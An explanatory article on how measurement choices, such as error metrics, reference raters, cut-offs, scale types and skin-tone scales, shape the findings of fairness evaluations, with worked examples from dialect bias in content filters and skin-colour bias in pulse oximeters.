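# How the choice of measurement scale shapes the conclusions of AI fairness evaluations

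## What a fairness evaluation measures and which choices it rests on

A fairness evaluation tests whether a system, such as a medical device, a face recogniser or a chatbot, works equally well for different groups of people. The groups may differ in skin colour, sex, language or anything else the evaluator has reason to care about. A difference in how well or how safely the system works for them is a *disparity*. Evaluators usually report it as one number, such as how many percentage points higher the error rate is for one group than for another.

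Before computing that number, evaluators have to decide how to group people, what to check the system's output against and which errors to count. Different defensible decisions can give different answers about the same system. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen, passed regulatory accuracy tests while overestimating oxygen in people with darker skin. Evaluations of AI systems can go wrong in much the same way.

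### A filter tested on two dialects

A content filter is a program that reads a text and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. Researchers have long suspected that these filters treat dialects unequally. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found that the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than those in Standard American English.

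Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran a more controlled test on safety filters for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five other dialects, so that each version describes the same picture as the original. The table shows how one open-source filter, NSFW-T, handled the standard prompts and those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE, also called African American English). The counts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

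| | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, flagged | 1,587 | 1,952 |
| Harmful prompts, passed (false negatives) | 629 | 264 |
| Harmless prompts, flagged (false positives) | 374 | 777 |
| Harmless prompts, passed | 2,026 | 1,623 |
| False negative rate | 28.4% | 11.9% |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 77.4% |

The *false negative rate* is the share of true cases that a test misses, here 629 of 2,216 harmful prompts in the standard dialect. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 374 of 2,400.

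Whether the filter serves AAVE speakers worse depends on the measure. It flags their harmless prompts about twice as often as those in the other dialect, but it also misses less than half as many of their harmful ones, because it is more likely to flag any prompt in AAVE. An evaluator who reported only accuracy, the share of all prompts that the filter sorts correctly, would find a gap of less than one point and might well conclude that the two dialects get the same service.

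Reporting only one of the two error rates is hardly better. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, found that four dedicated guard models raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models do on average. But two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, miss 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items.

### The choices behind the result

Six choices went into that table, and some version of them goes into any fairness evaluation.

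The *category scheme* is the rule that sorts people, images or texts into groups. Kim and colleagues got clean groups by having a model write the dialect versions, but no native speaker wrote or checked them. Researchers who work with real tweets have to estimate the dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used a statistical model of 60 million tweets and their locations, which gives every tweet a probability for each of four dialects. Some of the experiments kept the probability, while others put each tweet in its most probable dialect, which treats a tweet at 55% the same as one at 99%. Results also depend on where the borders between groups are drawn. Compared with standard English, NSFW-T's false positive rate rose by 28.2 points for Chicano English, barely changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 points for Jamaican English. If all five dialects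 are pooled as "non-standard", the rise is about 9 points, which doesn't match the change for any one of them.

The *reference instrument* is whatever the evaluator checks the system's output against. This is a blood test for an oximeter, and usually a panel of human raters or, increasingly, another language model for a filter. Raters make their own errors. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators who knew a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to label it offensive. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. The same filter could easily have a different false positive rate when checked against a panel of outsiders than when checked against a panel of group members.

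Then there is the *score*, the quantity that the evaluator computes for each group. It need not be an error rate. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, compared average outputs and found that a widely used toxicity model scores African American English 1.8 times as high as Standard American English. Nobody can work out from an average how many posts a platform would remove, because that depends on the *cut-off*, the score above which the filter flags a text. NSFW-T's cut-off is 0.5. A single cut-off can look neutral and still treat groups very differently. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a multilingual classifier whose typical score on harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. (Two of the three work at Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems of this general kind.)

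The *comparison* measures the disparity between the groups' scores. False positive rates of 32.4% and 15.6% differ by 16.8 percentage points, or by a factor of 2.1. With many groups, evaluators often report the *largest gap*, the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups.

The last choice is the *test sample*, which has to represent some larger population of texts. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. It reanalysed published results from 11 multilingual datasets, only one of which, an easy one, covered Haitian Creole. Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by average score, but 34th once the analysis separated the difficulty of the tests from the effect of the language.

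### Bias and precision

Any single reading contains some error. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write this out for a person's height:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the n-th reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. *Bias* is the average error, and in this technical sense the word does not imply prejudice. *Precision* is how closely repeated readings cluster around their own average. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of random scatter but not bias.

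What a fairness evaluator has to worry about most is bias that differs between groups. Write b_A and b_B for the bias in the readings of groups A and B. Then

measured gap = true gap + (b_A − b_B)

If a ruler adds a centimetre to everyone's height, the gap between two groups' averages is still correct, but if it adds more to one group, the gap is wrong however many people the evaluator measures. Jacobs and Wallach borrow an example from earlier research on dating sites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The average height difference between the sexes calculated from their profiles is therefore too large.

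### What arithmetic a scale allows

The numbers in an evaluation do not all support the same arithmetic. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the classic account. It defines measurement as assigning numerals to things by a rule, and the rule determines what the numerals mean. We can find out what they mean by asking which ways of recoding them would lose no information.

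| Scale | What the numbers record | Recoding that loses nothing | Statistics it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Counts, most common class | Dialect |
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Harm grades from 1 to 4 |
| Interval | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
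| Ratio | Equal ratios, true zero | x′ = ax | Coefficient of variation | Number of flagged posts |

Whether average harm ratings show a disparity can depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose raters grade posts from 1 (harmless) to 4 (threatening). Three posts in dialect A receive 1, 1 and 4, and three in dialect B receive 2, 2 and 2. Both dialects average 2, so the averages show no disparity. But the grades record only order, so another team could number the top grade 10 instead of 4. Dialect A would then average 4, twice as much as dialect B, for the same posts. The medians, 1 for dialect A and 2 for dialect B, are the same under either numbering.

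Ratios require even stronger assumptions about the scale. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The "1.8 times" that Ghimire reports describes the model's outputs. We could conclude that the model treats one dialect as 1.8 times as toxic only if those outputs measured toxicity on a ratio scale, and falling between 0 and 1 is not enough to establish that.

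Statisticians have long objected to Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the right statistic depends on the question, not on the type of scale. They retell an old story about a professor accused of selling the freshman football team unusually low jersey numbers. Jersey numbers are nominal, yet averaging them is a good way to test the accusation. They also ask where percentages belong in the scheme, since percentages are fixed at both ends and so can't be shifted. This makes the scheme hard to apply to fairness evaluation, whose error rates are percentages. Even Stevens conceded that means of ordinal data are often useful, and asked only for caution. The scheme is therefore a poor list of prohibited statistics, but the recoding check is still valid. If a disparity appears or vanishes when someone renumbers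 the same ordered grades, the disparity came from the numbering.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

A filter is supposed to detect harm, but harm cannot be measured directly. Jacobs and Wallach call an abstraction that people can only infer from what they observe a *construct*. The *operationalization* is the concrete procedure used to measure it. Problems arise when that procedure does not measure the construct accurately. For example, some US health programmes wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs, but the models that selected patients used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on other patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

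Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI evaluators should work more like social scientists, who have spent decades measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. Social scientists define a vague concept explicitly before deciding how to measure it. To measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups, evaluators would first list the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and only then write instructions for annotators. This separates flaws in the definition from flaws in the procedure. Members of the affected groups can spot that slurs are missing from the list, but it takes an engineer to find a bug that drops one pattern from the total.

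By their account, machine learning researchers tend to skip the definition. Two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, left crowdworkers to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is. The problem is harder for general-purpose systems because open-ended uses encourage vague targets like "general intelligence", as *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) points out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found that AI evaluators still pay limited attention to whether their instruments measure what they are supposed to.

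Social scientists judge a measure on two counts. *Reliability* means that similar inputs give similar results, and Jacobs and Wallach liken it to precision. They cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Validity* means that the results capture the construct, and they liken it to freedom from bias. It comes in degrees, and they distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it:

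- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the procedure covers the whole construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: the results agree with other sound measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity: the results do not track some other construct.
- Predictive validity: the results predict related facts that the procedure did not use.
- Hypothesis validity: the results bear out what researchers already know about the construct.
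- Consequential validity: the effects of using the results are acceptable.

Filters often have low convergent validity, meaning that they agree poorly with other measures of the same thing. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared a blocklist of words with three guardrail models and found agreement between 0.25 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three other filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails. Even high agreement would not have shown that the filters were valid, since two measures can share a flaw. For example, two crime-prediction tools that rely on arrest records will tend to agree, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

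To test discriminant validity, Kim and colleagues checked whether NSFW-T reacts to dialect or to any unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, on a measure of text similarity. Typos matched to AAVE changed the false positive rate by 0.03 points on average, while AAVE itself changed it by 16.8 points. The filter is therefore responding to dialect when it should be detecting harm.

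Fairness is also a construct, and people disagree about how to define it. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because defendants with that rating reoffended at the same rate in each. Both claims can be true, and when the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards of fairness.

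Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful posts and flags 10% of harmless ones in each of two dialects. If 500 of 1,000 posts in dialect A are harmful, it flags 400 of those and 50 harmless ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 1,000 posts in dialect B are harmful, it flags 80 of those and 90 harmless ones, so 47% of its flags are correct. The filter meets the standard of equal error rates but not the standard that flags should be equally likely to be correct in both dialects. Jacobs and Wallach see the choice between these standards as a dispute about values that people express in mathematical terms.

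Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, want evaluators to put those values on the table. An evaluator would name the harm or benefit at stake (b), the trait that should make no difference to it (s) and the factor that may justify different treatment (d). The system is fair if, for any two groups s and s′ and every level of d,

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

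where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit. For the filter, b is being flagged, s is dialect and d is whether the text is harmful. The condition then requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and NSFW-T fails on both.

### Hidden disparities and false ones

An evaluation can hide a disparity that exists, as the accuracy figures for NSFW-T do. Sabadin and colleagues found a starker case when they ran a keyword filter on test sentences in eleven languages. The filter flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences but only 4.3% of the harmless Arabic ones, so judged by false positives alone, Arabic looks like one of the best-served languages. But the filter's word list covered so little Arabic that it flagged almost nothing in the language, and it missed every Arabic sentence that expressed hate without slurs or profanity.

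An evaluation can also show a disparity that does not exist. The same paper simulates a system with a true error rate of exactly 10% in each of ten language varieties, tested on 100 texts per variety. The measured error rates still differ by chance. The largest gap, between the best and worst results, can never be negative, so chance differences push its average above zero. That average is 9.2 percentage points with 100 texts per variety and 4.6 with 400.

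## How pulse oximeters passed their accuracy tests while misreading darker skin

A pulse oximeter estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. SpO2 is the device's estimate, and SaO2 is the value a laboratory measures in a sample of arterial blood. Taking that sample is often painful and gives the value for only one moment, so most patients never have it done. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had the blood test. Doctors and nurses rely on the oximeter to spot *hypoxaemia*, or low blood oxygen, and a reading that is too high can hide it.

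Pulse oximeters misread oxygen levels more often in people with darker skin, but manufacturers' accuracy tests did little to reveal this. That was partly because the tests included so few people with darker skin, and partly because of how they turned errors into a score.

### From light to a percentage

The oximeter shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940) into the finger, and a sensor measures how much of each comes out. Haemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more infrared and less red light than haemoglobin without it, so the proportion of red to infrared light reaching the sensor depends on how much oxygen the blood holds.

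Skin, bone and veins absorb light too. To single out arterial blood, the device uses the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the arteries, and the light that reaches the sensor dips. For each colour, the device divides the size of this fluctuation (AC) by the steady level of light (DC), and then it takes the ratio of the two results:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

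When arterial blood loses oxygen, it absorbs more red light, so the red signal fluctuates more and R rises. The device looks up R on a calibration curve built from experiments and displays the matching SpO2.

In theory, skin colour cancels out. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared. Suppose the red signal has a steady level of 100 units and fluctuates by 2. If melanin blocks half of the red light, the steady level falls to 50 and the fluctuation to 1. The fluctuation is still 2% of the steady level, so R stays the same.

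In practice this does not seem to be enough, according to *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews prescription oximeters before they go on sale. One possible reason is that the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more. The light that gets through dark skin is then slightly redder than the light that went in, so the calibration curve no longer fits exactly.

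Putcha and colleagues looked for the effect in Hampshire pigs, which have dark and pale patches of skin. When the pigs' blood oxygen fell, the red signal responded less under dark skin than under pale. A device that responds too weakly to falling oxygen will read too high when oxygen is low, which is what researchers see in patients. It isn't clear how much of the human problem this explains. The pig sensor measured reflected light, whereas most fingertip clips measure light that passes through the finger. The FDA also points out that fingertips contain little melanin compared with the arm or torso, and that a weak pulse seems to make the problem worse.

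### The FDA's accuracy test

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes how to test a prescription oximeter. Healthy volunteers breathe gas with less and less oxygen, and at each level staff take an oximeter reading and a sample of arterial blood at the same moment. The FDA recommends:

- at least 10 volunteers, who vary in age and sex
- at least 200 paired readings, over a range of saturations from 70% to 100%
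- a range of skin pigmentations, with at least two "darkly pigmented" people or 15% of the group, whichever is larger
- an accuracy root mean square (A_RMS) of no more than 3.0 percentage points for finger clips, or 3.5 for ear clips and sensors that measure reflected light.

The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may use another method that satisfies the law. Most oximeters for sport or general wellness are sold without FDA review.

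A_RMS summarises the errors in all the paired readings:

A_RMS = √( Σ (SpO2 − SaO2)² / n )

where n is the number of pairs. Because of the squaring, readings that are too high cannot cancel out readings that are too low. If we measure scatter as the standard deviation of the errors, then

A_RMS² = bias² + scatter²

A limit of 3 points is fairly loose. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 68% of readings fall within 3 points of the true value and about 95% within 6. A patient whose oximeter shows 93% could easily have a true saturation of 90%.

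The FDA also asked manufacturers to submit the average bias and error plots for each volunteer and for the whole group. But the FDA says that A_RMS, pooled over all readings from all volunteers, has been the main measure of performance. The 2013 guidance sets no separate limit for volunteers with dark skin and gives no method for deciding who counts as "darkly pigmented". Most manufacturers sorted volunteers into two or three groups, such as light, medium and dark, without using a standard colour scale.

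### How a device can pass

Suppose a manufacturer tests ten volunteers and takes the same number of readings from each. The scatter is 2 points for everyone. The device has no bias for the eight volunteers with lighter skin, but reads 3 points too high on average for the two with darker skin. Then

pooled A_RMS = √(0.8 × (0² + 2²) + 0.2 × (3² + 2²)) = √5.8 ≈ 2.41

A_RMS for the two alone = √(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.61

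The device passes comfortably, but it would fail if the limit applied separately to the two volunteers with darker skin. The bias in their readings could grow to 5 points before the pooled figure reached 3.0.

Calculating A_RMS separately for each group would not reliably fix this when a group has only two people. Even among people with similar skin, a device will read higher for some than for others. Suppose this personal bias has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each person's readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 20 readings from each of two people, the standard error of their average bias is √(1/2 + 4/40), or about 0.77 points, so a group bias of 1 point could easily go unnoticed. Ten times as many readings would only reduce the standard error to 0.71, because the manufacturer would still be measuring the same two people.

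Testing more people would solve that problem, but A_RMS could still hide a disparity. For people with lighter skin, a hypothetical device reads 1.5 points too high on average at an SaO2 of 91% and 1.5 points too low at 97%. For people with darker skin, every reading is one point higher. The scatter is 2 points for everyone, and half of the readings come from each oxygen level.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
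|---|---|---|
| Bias at SaO2 91% | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Bias at SaO2 97% | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| A_RMS over both levels | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| At SaO2 91%, share of readings above 94% | 23% | 40% |
| At SaO2 97%, share of readings at or below 94% | 23% | 11% |

The device passes the test for both groups, with almost the same score. But if a doctor treats 94% or below as a warning, the device misses low oxygen 40% of the time in people with darker skin and 23% of the time in people with lighter skin. When the true level is 91%, readings centre on 93.5% for darker skin and 92.5% for lighter skin, so many more readings for darker skin are above 94%. The scores are still similar because, at the higher oxygen level, the extra percentage point brings readings for darker skin closer to the true value, which nearly offsets the larger errors at the lower level.

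The comparison also depends on how many readings come from each level. If only 16% came from the 91% level, A_RMS would fall to 2.3 for darker skin and stay at 2.5 for lighter skin. The device would then look more accurate on darker skin, even though it would still miss 40% of low readings in that group.

### What researchers found before and after 2013

Evidence of the problem predates the FDA's guidance. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, credits Bickler and colleagues with the first report, in 2005, that some oximeters overestimate oxygen in healthy volunteers with dark skin. Bickler's group later found that the overestimate was greatest when arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) was below 80%.

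The 2013 guidance changed manufacturers' public reporting only a little. Ferryman and colleagues searched 767 FDA clearance summaries for 17 terms to do with race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. At least one term appeared in 17 of 412 summaries (4.1%) from before the guidance, in 12 of 87 (13.8%) from 2013 to 2015, and in 67 of 268 (25%) from 2016 onwards. Manufacturers send the FDA more data than they publish, so a manufacturer whose summary used none of these terms may still have tested people with dark skin. But a hospital choosing an oximeter usually couldn't tell from the summary whether it had.

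A study published in December 2020 brought the problem to wide attention. Researchers at the University of Michigan used records of adults receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital and paired each oximeter reading with a blood test taken within ten minutes of it. Among oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, they counted how often the blood test showed an SaO2 below 88%. Doctors call this combination hidden, or occult, hypoxaemia. It occurred in 88 of 749 pairs from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 pairs from white patients (3.6%). In records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients.

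These are large differences, but hospital records are hard to interpret. They give a patient's race, which is a poor guide to skin colour. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* criticises studies like this one for mixing devices from several manufacturers and then drawing conclusions about oximeters in general. Oxygen levels can also change in ten minutes, which the FDA suggests is one reason oximeters often look worse in hospital records than in the laboratory.

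The rate of hidden hypoxaemia also depends on how common hypoxaemia is. Suppose an oximeter reads between 92% and 96% for 20% of patients with hypoxaemia and 50% of patients without it, whatever their skin colour. If 10% of one group has hypoxaemia, about 4% of the patients in that group with those readings have hidden hypoxaemia. If 25% of another group has it, the rate is about 12%, so a device that is equally accurate for both groups would produce a gap much like the one in Michigan.

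The researchers had some evidence against this explanation. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation left the Michigan figures almost unchanged, at 11.4% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. They also calculated the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with hypoxaemia has a lower oximeter reading than a randomly chosen pair without it. The AUC does not depend on how common hypoxaemia is, and it was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients.

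Other studies of hospital records found similar disparities. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports an average bias of 4.3 points in Black children and 3.5 in white children. The difference is less than one point, yet hidden hypoxaemia was present in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans in general hospital care, found that readings for Black patients had greater bias and more scatter.

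The FDA also summarises a 2022 review in which Shi and colleagues combined results from earlier studies. On average, oximeters overestimated oxygen by 1.11 points in people with dark skin and by 1.52 points in people described in the studies as Black or African American. Shi and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate to low. They also noted that the devices' bias and overall accuracy still met international thresholds.

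How much harm this has done is less clear. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with hidden hypoxaemia do worse than patients without it. But few studies examined whether hidden hypoxaemia leads to worse outcomes for Black patients in particular, and the reviewers considered the evidence insufficient for a firm conclusion.

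### The EXAKT study

A stronger study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), took both readings at the same time and measured skin colour directly. The study, known as EXAKT, tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to COVID patients to use at home.

The 903 participants were adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units, and the researchers deliberately oversampled people with darker skin. Just before a routine blood test, staff put two of the study's oximeters on fingers of the same hand and recorded the readings, which gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. Staff also measured the skin on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light. The researchers converted these measurements to the individual typology angle, a continuous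 measure of skin colour. They classed 150 patients as having dark skin and another 305 as having brown skin.

Martin and colleagues summarized their results by comparing a typical patient with dark skin to a typical patient with light skin. At the same SaO2, the five devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for the patient with dark skin. These differences look small next to a 3-point limit on A_RMS.

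The misreadings had a large effect on how often the devices missed low oxygen levels. The NHS told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. Martin and colleagues therefore measured how often a device showed more than 94% when the true value was 92% or less. This false negative rate ranged across the devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Depending on the device, it was between 5.3 and 35.3 percentage points higher for dark skin. The false positive rate was lower for dark skin.

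A_RMS showed none of this clearly and had no consistent pattern across skin colours, for two reasons. First, most of it came from scatter, and the formula gives little weight to a small bias when scatter is large. With a scatter of 3 points, adding a bias of 1 point raises A_RMS only from 3.0 to about 3.2. Second, like the imaginary device in the table above, each device overestimated oxygen below a certain saturation and underestimated it above that level. Higher readings for darker skin therefore made the error worse at low saturations but could reduce it at high ones.

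Some of that tipping pattern may be a statistical artefact. The blood test also has random error, so an unusually low result is often low partly by chance. The oximeter doesn't share that error, so even an unbiased oximeter will tend to read higher than the blood test at the low end and lower at the high end. The FDA warns about this effect, which statisticians call regression to the mean. But it is unlikely to explain the difference between skin colours, because it should affect patients with light and dark skin similarly at any given SaO2.

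Martin and colleagues say their findings undermine the "simplistic view" that oximeters work worse on darker skin, and they have a point. The devices read higher on darker skin, but whether that is worse depends on the patient's oxygen level and on whether one counts missed cases or false alarms. The image filter NSFW-T had the same kind of trade-off in reverse with African American English.

But fewer false alarms don't make up for missed cases of low oxygen, because a false alarm may lead to unnecessary oxygen or a wasted trip to hospital, while a missed case can delay urgent treatment. The AUC also tended to fall as skin got darker. If readings for darker skin were only shifted up by a constant amount, the AUC would not change, and doctors could correct for the shift by using a higher warning level. The lower AUC suggests that a higher warning level would not remove the whole disparity,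 although a different mix of oxygen levels among patients with darker skin could also have lowered the AUC.

### Conflicting results and critically ill patients

Not every careful study has found an effect. Martin and colleagues cite two of the largest earlier studies that, like theirs, collected new readings from patients. In one, with 394 intensive care patients, bias was greater in people with darker skin. In the other, with 400 hospital inpatients and outpatients in Australia and New Zealand, skin colour made no difference to accuracy. Both studies relied on subjective judgements of skin colour, which would make any real difference harder to detect. The second study's result may also reflect its choice of patients. If most of them had plenty of oxygen in their blood, there would have been few readings in the range where EXAKT found the overestimates.

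EXAKT has the opposite problem, because its patients were so ill. People in intensive care often have poor circulation in their fingers, and earlier research suggests this worsens the effect of skin colour. The gap could therefore be smaller among people using the same devices at home. Even in this group, only 16% of the blood tests showed an SaO2 of 92% or less, and very low values were too rare to estimate hidden hypoxaemia precisely. The researchers did not evaluate hospital-grade oximeters, so their results provide little evidence about the devices in the Michigan study.

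Poor circulation cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in healthy volunteers. Martin and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which Leeb and colleagues (2024) tested 11 fingertip oximeters and measured skin colour with an instrument. Five devices had an A_RMS above 3%, and nine performed worse on the darkest skin, so at least four of those nine must have met the 3% limit.

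Laboratory tests also use healthy volunteers, who have good circulation and sit still, while many of the patients who depend on oximeters are seriously ill. The FDA acknowledges that it is difficult to predict from tests on healthy people how a device will perform in critically ill patients. A laboratory test may therefore understate a disparity that gets worse with poor circulation, even if it includes enough people with dark skin.

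### The new international standard

Manufacturers also follow a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which for years was no stricter than the FDA's guidance about who took part in testing. Martin and colleagues say the 2017 edition required only ten people and had no requirements on skin colour, while the FDA says that edition did not specify a number of people. The standard used A_RMS as its only measure of accuracy.

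ISO replaced that edition in April 2026. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) requires more participants, with a more even spread of skin pigmentation, and lowers the maximum A_RMS. It also requires manufacturers to work out the *differential bias*, which measures how far the average error for each participant depends on a factor such as skin pigmentation. (The FDA proposed new guidance of its own in January 2025.)

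If the manufacturer in the first example had calculated differential bias with enough volunteers, the 3-point bias would have been plain. Smaller differences are harder to judge. In EXAKT, a difference of no more than 1.5 points in average readings accompanied a difference of up to 35 points in false negative rates, and Martin and colleagues conclude that neither bias nor A_RMS adequately reflects such gaps. A limit on differential bias will protect patients only if it is strict enough to keep false negative rates similar. To calculate differential bias, manufacturers also need a reliable way to measure each volunteer's skin colour.

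## What the Fitzpatrick, Monk and instrument-based skin scales record

Researchers have no agreed method for measuring skin colour in a fairness test. The FDA acknowledges this in its 2024 briefing paper, which ranks the methods in use from least to most quantitative:

| Method | The FDA's assessment |
|---|---|
| Self-identified race or ethnicity | Little or no information about pigment |
| Words such as "light" and "dark" | No standard scale, so skin varies widely within a group |
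| Fitzpatrick skin type | Depends on a questionnaire; some people use it as a colour scale |
| Colour charts, such as the Monk scale | Subjective, but standard colours reduce the variation |
| Optical instruments | No human judgement, but some measures lack a standard |
| Biopsy | Measures melanin, but some steps depend on who reads the sample |

A Fitzpatrick type describes how skin reacts to the sun, a match to a skin tone chart describes how it looks to an observer, and an instrument reading describes the light it reflects. The three measures are usually correlated, which is why people often substitute one for another.

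### From a sunburn questionnaire to a colour chart

In 1975 the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced a questionnaire for psoriasis patients. Their treatment combined ultraviolet light with a drug that makes skin more sensitive to it, and doctors had to choose a safe first dose. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, the questionnaire was meant for "persons with white skin" and took no account of skin colour. Patients graded how red their skin was a day after their first unprotected sun exposure of the summer and how tanned it was after a week, as *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* describes. Their answers put them in one of four types. Two more followed in 1988, according to Norton, in *Skin pigmentation, race and ethnicity*, which gives the modern scale:

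- Type I always burns and never tans.
- Type II burns easily and tans poorly.
- Type III burns first, then tans.
- Type IV burns a little and tans easily.
- Type V rarely burns and tans dark.
- Type VI never burns and always tans dark.

Although the Fitzpatrick scale describes each type by how skin reacts to the sun, dermatologists defined types V and VI by brown or black skin, or by ethnic origin. The scale therefore mixed two criteria before people began using it as a colour chart.

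The Fitzpatrick colour chart has no official version. Websites and papers show six swatches labelled I to VI, but the colours differ between sources. Even so, oximeter manufacturers that named a skin scale in their FDA submissions most often named Fitzpatrick's or the von Luschan scale, a set of 36 glass tiles that anthropologists once used to classify races.

AI researchers adopted the Fitzpatrick scale too. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They labelled the faces by Fitzpatrick type, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, *TrustSkin*, 2025). Mislabelling a few faces near the line between types III and IV could hardly have produced a difference that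 large. A follow-up audit found that the companies had since narrowed the gaps considerably (Balestrio, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026).

Fitzpatrick 17k (2021), a collection of about 17,000 photographs of skin conditions, applied the scale to medical AI. Annotators assigned Fitzpatrick types by looking at the pictures, without asking the patients whether they burn in the sun.

Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, tested how well people can guess Fitzpatrick type from an image. Dermatologists had assigned types to 64 patients based on the patients' answers about burning and tanning. Users of a medical quiz app then judged close-up images of the patients' skin, and their majority answer matched the dermatologist's type for 55.8% of lesions. They did best on type VI (79.6%) and worst on type IV (36.1%). Annotators may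 do better with ordinary photographs, which show more of the person than close-ups.

### Problems with Fitzpatrick types as colours

People of the same Fitzpatrick type can have quite different skin colours. Weir and colleagues measured skin colour with an instrument and calculated the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of colours within categories with the distance between them. Lower values mean tighter, better-separated categories. The index was 10.6 for Fitzpatrick types and 2.7 for Monk shades. Part of that difference arises because each patient had a single Fitzpatrick type for the whole body, while raters chose a Monk shade for each body site. But most datasets also assign a single Fitzpatrick type to each person.

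The types are also unevenly spaced. *Unifying the spectrum* (Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a typical Fitzpatrick chart with measurements of 2,113 people's foreheads. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), neighbouring swatches from I to IV are about 10 units apart, while V and VI are about 30 apart. The swatches for types I and II are lighter than any forehead in the data. The chart therefore divides light skin tones finely, including some that may not exist, and the darkest tones coarsely.

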